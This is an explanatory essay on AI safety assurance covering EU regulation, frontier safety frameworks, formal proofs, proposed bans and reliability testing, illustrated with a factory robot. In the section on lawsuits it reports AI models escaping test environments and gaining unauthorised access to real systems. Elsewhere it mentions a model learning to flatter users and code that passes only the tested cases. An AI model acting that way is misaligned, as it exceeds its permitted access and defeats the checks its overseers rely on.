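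The arrangement separates the people who want to release a model from those who check it. A head of research who has spent months on the model may be slower than others to see a reason for delay. The chief risk officer has no product to launch, and the internal auditor examines the work of both and reports to the board. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

Measure 8.2 requires the board and management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to these people. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Its examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use.

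In its October 2026 report, the European Commission concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it sees the greatest need for clarification there. It interprets the measures by their wording, related law and purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect. It compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the analysis to set priorities for providers and draw up a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Reading the measures by their purpose makes it hard to defend an organisation chart on its own, because a chief risk officer could appear on the chart yet have no computing budget and learn of releases only when they are publicly announced.

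Internal audit is new to the frontier AI industry, although *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s. The paper finds that assurance of frontier AI still mostly covers narrow technical subjects. An auditor who knows how to test whether a board receives accurate information could therefore broaden that assurance, but may need help to recognise a badly designed capability test.

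The Commission can now check what companies tell it. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including the power to run its own evaluations and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The first formal requests for information followed later that month. Some asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

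### Frontier safety frameworks and abilities nobody foresaw

Some developers wrote frameworks of this kind before the EU required any. Anthropic published the first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and credits these frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the EU.

Like the inability argument in a safety case, the basic method starts with a capability threshold for each severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have specific safeguards in place, such as filters on dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft.

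Capability thresholds determine when a company applies safeguards, but they usually don't include an estimate of the risk that remains. A company can therefore apply every required safeguard without knowing how likely a catastrophe still is.

OpenAI and Anthropic deal differently with an ability that is not on the list. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has explained how its safety work fits the EU code. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has a short list of "tracked" categories with thresholds and safeguards, and a second list of "research" categories that the company is still studying. An ability can move to the tracked list if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. This is sensible, because nobody can enforce a threshold without a test, but no test exists for a truly new ability.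 Such an ability could stay on the research list, without a threshold, while models that have it go on sale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies more on written judgement. It commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned improvements. The company can discuss a surprising ability in a report as soon as it notices it, before anyone has designed a test. But this discussion has no automatic consequence, whereas a model that crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds needs the matching safeguards.

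Neither framework is organised around how a model works internally, so a new design matters mainly through its effects. This helps the frameworks remain useful as designs change, but it can delay a warning. For example, if a new architecture makes a model's reasoning unreadable, the developer loses a means of supervision before any dangerous ability appears.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores frameworks partly on whether they require further risk modelling when novel risks are found after release. Other criteria include a board risk committee and an internal audit function. Because the scores are based on what a framework includes, a company can score well for a procedure it has never used.

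### A certified developer releases a new design

Suppose the supplier of the factory robot's replacement model has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has signed the EU code. The model has a new architecture, and the supplier plans to release it in two weeks. The robot maker sends an auditor.

| Subject | What the auditor can confirm | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The team listed risks, consulted outside experts and spent time on open-ended testing | Whether the list includes dangers peculiar to the new design |
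| Capability tests | The testers had access to a version without safeguards, and 20 working days | Whether tests developed for the old design reveal everything the new one can do |
| Safeguards | Monitoring of the old model's written reasoning caught most planted errors | Whether the new model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches decisions |
| Power to stop | The chief risk officer does not run research, and delayed a release last year | Whether she would do it again with a competitor about to launch |
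| Records | The report to the AI Office describes the architecture and the conditions that would undermine the decision to release | Whether the supplier would notice if one of those conditions arose |
| Use in the factory | The supplier has a channel for customers to report incidents | Whether the model will try to climb onto a press |

The auditor can confirm a good deal about the supplier, and this is of some use to the robot maker because a supplier with working records is more likely to admit a problem and to know which customers it affects. The unknowns are mostly about the model, and reading more of the supplier's documents would not resolve them, so the robot maker still needs the separate protective stop and the limit on how high the robot can lift its feet.

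The 20 working days come from the code, which gives that period as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Under the code, the time should also reflect how novel the method is, so an auditor could reasonably ask why the supplier allowed no extra time for a new design.

### Good processes and unsafe products

Critics object that a company can follow good procedures and still build something dangerous. The Nimrod aircraft had an expensive safety case but was still unsafe, and a company can likewise fill in risk registers without making its systems safer. No published study appears to show that AI developers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer serious incidents than those without one.

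Functional-safety engineers already rely on process when they follow IEC 61508's development methods for software. Those methods address mistakes that programmers are known to make. Researchers know much less about which practices prevent a general-purpose model from acquiring a dangerous ability, so the case for relying on process is weaker for AI.

An audit of the developer's processes shows how far to trust its test results. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 200 attempts. A model that could succeed 1.5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of producing that result. If the developer ran five such batches and reported only the one with the fewest successes, the chance would be about 22%, and the result would be much weaker evidence. The test report would look the same in both cases, but an auditor who examines the computer logs can tell them apart without knowing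 anything about the model's architecture.

This defence works only if the auditor can see the developer's choices. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Auditors could then see, for example, that one developer stops testing after a fixed number of days and another stops when it finds nothing new. They could compare these practices with later incidents, though the taxonomy alone would not show which practice is safer.

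### When a developer rewrites its own rules

An assessor who relies on a company's rules also has to consider whether the company will keep them. Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible.

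Under its new safety policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic argued that a careful company that paused alone would let its least careful rivals decide how fast the industry moves, and could no longer keep up its own research on safety.

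Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

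Karnofsky is right about the text, but that does not help an assessor much. A stop rule matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by stopping, usually because of competition. If the developer can drop the rule because of competition, an assessor should treat the rule as a statement of present intentions.

Anthropic later acted more cautiously than its critics might have expected. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Outsiders can also follow results from its roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its weapons filters that would match the participants in its public bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding them. The company reported success in October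 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training and, nine months later, voluntarily paused releases. Its written rules were a poor guide to its behaviour in both cases. The November decision to pause is evidence that its managers take the risk seriously, but they can end the pause whenever they choose.

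One remedy is to put the stop rule in law, where the developer cannot change it. Amodei's essay proposes legislation, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its principles, which include compulsory risk assessment, testing and auditing. In the EU, the AI Office has already restricted the argument from competition. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Such clauses let a company relax its safeguards by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from models already available. The restriction is useful, but signatories still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they can revise those criteria if they record the change and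 send the office the new version.

The robot maker can partly protect itself by contract. It can require the supplier to give notice before changing any rule on stopping releases, and to keep the old model available while the robot maker decides whether the change matters.

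## Requiring proof before deployment, or withholding it

A developer who writes a safety case has to justify releasing the system, but reviewers may accept expert judgement where measurements are insufficient. For the most dangerous systems, some researchers want a mathematical guarantee that other people can check. Others believe that nobody has an adequate method for showing that advanced AI is safe, and would stop companies from deploying it, or even developing it, until such a method exists. Both demands can apply to systems that do not exist yet, because neither depends on how a system works inside.

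### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for requiring proof before deployment. It argues that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a serious fault. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4%.

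They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee made from three parts.

| Part | What it does | Example: the factory robot's stop |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | How fast the robot can move and how hard it can brake |
| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | The robot halts within a set distance after its scanner detects someone |
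| Verifier | Produces evidence that the system meets the specification, in a form others can audit | A computer-checked proof of the longest possible stopping distance |

The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it does not have to describe the whole world. When its builders are unsure, they have to make it overestimate the danger where feasible.

The best guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every possible input. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2 and automated attempts to fool the system at level 4. They count only level 8 and above as strong. At level 8, the tester knows how much of the system's range of possible states remains untested.

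The AI doesn't have to be interpretable, because the verifier can check the whole system around it, or each of its outputs before that output takes effect. The operator should also monitor for signs that the world model is wrong, and have a trustworthy back-up ready to bring the system to a safe state. A regulator could approve a system for a limited period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passed verification again. This also makes the proof easier, since it has to cover only that period.

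### A proof for the factory robot

Suppose the hazard analysis requires the humanoid robot to halt within 0.6 metres after its scanner detects a person. A speed limiter, separate from the general-purpose model, keeps the robot at or below 1.5 metres per second. The stop takes at most 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then slows down by at least 3 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed times the reaction time, plus its speed squared over twice the deceleration:

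1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 metres

The robot stops with 7.5 centimetres to spare. The result also covers every lower speed, because both terms shrink as the speed falls. Faster reactions and harder braking shorten the distance too, so 0.525 metres is the worst case.

The maker also has to prove that the limiter works. Its program can be very short, because it only has to pass on speed commands up to 1.5 metres per second and replace higher ones with 1.5. A verifier can prove that it does so for every possible command, which no set of tests could do. Because the proof assumes that the general-purpose model may send any command, it covers the present model, the replacement due in two years, and even a model that is trying to hit someone, provided that no model can bypass the limiter.

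Without the limiter, a replacement model that walked at 3 metres per second would need 1.8 metres to stop. Doubling the speed more than triples the distance, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

The same method can include the worker. People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having the world model allow a set of human behaviours and proving that the specification holds for each one. If the worker may walk in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, the worst case is walking straight towards the robot. The robot takes 0.6 seconds to halt, during which the worker covers 0.96 metres, so the scanner must detect the worker at least 1.485 metres away. A worker who runs at 3 metres per second is outside this world model, so the proof does not guarantee that worker's safety. To protect a worker running at that speed, the scanner would need a range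 of 2.325 metres.

The other assumptions can fail in a similar way:

| Assumption | How it could be false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stop reacts within 0.1 seconds | Another program on the same computer delays it to 0.4 seconds | The robot travels 0.975 metres |
| The floor lets the robot slow by 3 metres per second every second | Spilled oil reduces this to 1 | The robot travels 1.275 metres |
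| The robot stays upright while braking | It topples forwards | A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres away |
| The scanner detects everyone nearby | A worker is kneeling behind a crate | The stop does not begin |

In each case the calculation is still correct, but it describes a robot and a factory that differ from the real ones. The maker can reduce this problem by measuring the floor's grip, or by proving the result for an oily floor and accepting a lower speed limit.

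The specification is limited too, because it covers only how far the robot travels. A swinging arm would need a second specification, which the maker would write only after somebody thought of that hazard.

### Objections to formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complicated to model accurately, even in principle. They reply that engineers can include their uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot stops for people 500 times in an eight-hour shift, works 250 shifts a year, and its world model is wrong for at most one stop in a million. The guarantee holds for a year with probability of about 88%. If every error were dangerous, the stop could fail about six times in 100,000 hours, which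 is too often even for SIL 1. Even a perfect proof is therefore of limited value unless the measurements behind it are also very good.

They also argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers ordinary testing, which also depends on assumptions, usually unwritten, about the conditions of use.

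Another of their replies is less convincing. They argue that an AI able to take control from people would have to plan reliably in the real world, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are too. But the people who have to audit the AI's world model might not be able to read it. An AI can also do harm without planning well, as when a robot misjudges the weight of a crate.

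Specifications are difficult for a different reason. An engineer can define a collision by distance and speed, but nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice from a chatbot, because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do next. Developers can measure a substitute, such as how often users complain, but an AI that optimises for few complaints may learn to flatter people. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI could help write one by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

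They also recommend specifying the whole system instead of each component. An engineer who cannot define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian can still require that the car does not hit one. This works well for the factory robot but does little for the chatbot, because the chatbot's whole system includes its users and everything they might do with an answer.

A proof about software can also fail because of the hardware. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips that ran them. The researchers propose building up from simple components, such as sensors and memory, each with its own proof and a way of revealing tampering. They expect some narrow guarantees to be feasible long before a general one, for example a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that provably work only in permitted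 places.

### What cheaper proofs change

Cost has kept formal proof out of most products. The US defence research agency DARPA showed in its HACMS programme that formal proof could work on real machines. The programme's formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme she directs, that the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with the size of the system.

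AI is removing much of this obstacle. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades, and computers checked the proofs step by step. An AI that can do this can also help prove that a speed limiter or a firewall works as specified.

An assessor does not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may take enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker. The same applies to machines controlled by neural networks. Engineers can train a second network to produce a "certificate", a mathematical function whose existence implies that the machine stays within safe limits. Checking the finished certificate is much easier than training the network that produces it.

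Proofs are also harder to cheat than tests, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). An AI that wrote the robot's limiter could pass a set of tests by handling only the tested commands correctly, but it would have to handle every command correctly to pass a proof checker.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, the maker will still have to decide what to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of their open problems long before AI solved them, but nobody has a comparable statement of what makes a factory robot safe. Suppose the maker asks an AI to prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 1.5 metres per second. The proof could be correct and the robot could still reach 2 metres per second on a ramp, because the maker specified the commanded speed instead of the actual speed. A limiter that never lets the robot move would also satisfy either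 requirement, even though it would make the robot useless.

Ammann expects that as proof becomes easier, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. Her programme funds tools that help people examine both, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She also says that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. For the robot, the assessor would have to confirm that the maker installed the version of the limiter covered by the proof.

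The maker still gains a lot, because an AI may be able to write a new proof quickly if a change to the limiter's program invalidates the old one. The engineers could use the time saved to check the floor, the scanners and the list of hazards, where the remaining errors are more likely to be.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The programme that Ammann directs was the most direct attempt to put this view into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024 under Dalrymple, who wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", which would verify that an output was safe before letting it through.

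ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had intended to develop in specialised systems would probably arrive without the programme. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely and had turned to making society more resilient.

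The programme now has £59 million in backing and runs until the end of 2027. Eight of its projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA planned the work in eight-week sprints so that teams could keep raising their ambitions as AI improved, according to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

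ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of agreement, and does not report that the mathematics failed. The change still leaves a gap in the evidence, because success with software will not show whether anyone can model a factory floor or a hospital ward well enough. Software is the easiest place to apply formal proof, since a program's surroundings are largely other programs. Ammann intends to extend the tools to physical systems later. One design she describes, similar to what the factory robot would need, combines a main controller, a monitor and a back-up controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together.

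### The case for waiting

If nobody can guarantee that a system is safe, its developer could wait to deploy it. TR 5469's class III covers technologies for which no adequate assurance method is known, and functional-safety engineers respond by assigning the protective function to another component. Advocates of a pause believe no such component exists for the most advanced general-purpose AI.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on this basis in September 2026. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process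 for reviewing models. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that after the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

Under the pause, a developer could end its own wait by satisfying the reviewers once the agency had opened, but under the permanent ban, even a perfect guarantee would not make a superintelligent system legal.

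On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

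Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes the different conditions that other plaintiffs have requested. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI could meet Florida's condition by accepting an overseer, but the eight states' condition could amount to a ban because no accepted test for such alignment exists. The nonprofits' ceiling would require an agreed measure of capability, and would block a new model that was both safer and slightly more capable than the last.

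All these plaintiffs are concerned with development as well as deployment, and events in 2026 help explain why. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Requiring proof before release would not have prevented these incidents, because the models were still being tested. A developer who accepted the demand for proof would also have to apply it to the test environment, which may be easier to specify than the model.

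The Los Angeles Times quoted statements supporting the bill from some people who build these systems. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of present development. In 2025, Anthropic's Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past cases, but they carry some weight because the people making them know the technology well and two of them are criticising the business that employs them.

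The companies have sometimes stopped voluntarily. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and Anthropic paused releases in November. Supporters of the bill want to take that decision away from the developer, whose own release thresholds can change.

### The case against waiting

Opponents begin with the benefits that people would lose. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that better AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A delay that holds up a treatment does harm, even though nobody can name the patients who would have recovered. The loss depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. The sponsors tie its end to the new agency's rules, so a slow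 or underfunded agency could prolong it for years. Castro does not estimate how much risk the country would accept in exchange for the benefits, and someone who shared Scholz's expectations would not find those benefits sufficient.

The bill's definitions may also cover systems already in ordinary use. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen examines its list of six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that existing models can already automate such research, so by their own account it would outlaw those models. The penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

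This definition could cover the car-parts factory. If the robot's general-purpose model can also write and run AI experiments, the factory has a system with a listed characteristic, even though it uses the model only to carry crates. An exemption based on use would protect the factory, but somebody could copy the model and use it for research.

Sponsors might accept part of Schlangen's criticism, since they want to stop today's leading developers. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would be narrower, but its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions only once and does not define. They would need to decide, for example, whether a company breaks the law when its engineers use AI to write most of the code for the next model.

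Many critics fear that developers elsewhere would carry on. ITIF warns that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a column hostile to the bill, quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "too broad" but finds parts of the bill defensible. In response to such concerns, the sponsors propose making international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but they have little support from the government that would negotiate those agreements. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence.

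Formal guarantees could eventually make an agreement easier to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that some nuclear treaties succeeded largely because each side could verify what the others were doing. Countries that distrust one another could check a proof that an AI system meets a shared specification, or use chips that provably run only within agreed limits. They would first need to write that specification together, and ARIA's experience suggests agreeing on it will take longer than developing the next generation of AI.

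An assurance organisation cannot ban a technology, but it can refuse to vouch for a particular use. If the factory's assessor finds no adequate evidence for the robot's new model, the factory could run the robot behind a fence at first, or limit it to 0.3 metres per second near people. At that speed, with the same reaction time and braking, the robot would stop within 4.5 centimetres. The factory would lose some output while the maker gathered evidence. The developer of a model that answers questions online could restrict access to a small group of vetted users, although this would not contain a model that could break out of its test environment.

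## Can tests before deployment show that a new system is reliable?

A factory that keeps its robot behind a fence while the maker gathers evidence needs to know how much evidence is enough. The simplest method is to run the robot and count its failures. If it drops a crate every day, a few weeks will give a fair estimate of the rate. But a protective stop at SIL 2 should fail dangerously less than once in a century of running, so measuring its failure rate this way would take too long.

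The arithmetic of such tests is not in dispute. The five views differ on what an assessor may accept in place of the hours of testing that nobody can run.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose a machine fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, a tester needs a run so long that a machine failing exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

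e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

| Limit to support | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours (upper limit of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in a million hours (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

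Eighteen humanoid robots running day and night could finish the 300,000-hour test in the two years before their maker replaces the model, but the three-million-hour test would take 172 robots. Each failure lengthens the test, to about 4.7 ÷ λ hours in total after one failure and about 6.3 ÷ λ after two.

Functions that act only on demand are much easier to test. If a relief valve is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 100, about 300 demands without a failure support the claim that it meets this limit, and an engineer can trigger a valve 300 times in a few days.

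The formula depends on assumptions that an AI system can easily violate. Each trial has to be independent of the others, so a robot that walks the same empty aisle for 300,000 hours has in effect repeated one trial. The system has to stay the same, so testing has to start again after a change of model, or even after a repair. The test conditions have to match the conditions of use. Someone also has to notice every failure, which is easy when a valve sticks but much harder when a model gives a plausible wrong answer.

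### The limits that software engineers found

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

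The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the wait. One was to find and fix bugs, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, the probability that a program failed on a given input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% over six bug fixes. By extending that line, they calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But rarer bugs take longer to find, and at ten inputs a second the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

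Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Like redundant neural networks, the versions can fail together. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. They could detect this only because the failures were frequent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

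Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that the required dependability is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the 1993 paper grew out of requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

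A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than people tend to assume. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees T hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance of another t hours without one as T ÷ (T + t). After one clean year, the chance of a second is 50%, and the chance of nine more is 10%. This starting assumption is pessimistic because it gives a lot of weight to very high failure rates. An assessor who knows that the software is short, or that its developers have a good record, can reasonably start from a more favourable assumption, but the added confidence then comes from that knowledge and not from the test.

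Measuring reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that handles one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Testing would take far longer for a flight computer or a robot's balance controller, which would handle at least ten inputs a second.

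### Driverless cars before release

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a trial, they asked how many miles without a death would support the claim that driverless cars do no worse:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

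A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take them 12.5 years. This is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars kill nobody. Less convenient assumptions produce much longer tests:

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
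| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

If self-driving cars were only 5% better than people at avoiding deaths, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show it. The human fatality rate used for comparison also changes, and had fallen by more than a third since 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommended adding simulation, staged scenarios and pilot schemes. They thought that even with these methods, it might not be possible to establish safety before the public began using the cars.

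A company can measure its injury rate with a realistic amount of driving, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

### Driverless cars after release

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since driven almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

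Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. Kristofer Kusano of Waymo explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that the company's researchers took the human figures from police reports and filtered them by vehicle type, road type and area. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, and raised the count of human drivers' injury crashes because people don't report about a third of them.

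On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. The 95% figure reflects a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small number, the usual Poisson calculation makes it consistent with a true reduction of anywhere between 85% and 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. Even an 85% reduction would mean far fewer of these crashes than with human drivers.

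Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the official descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. They discarded about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, was not a crash, or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

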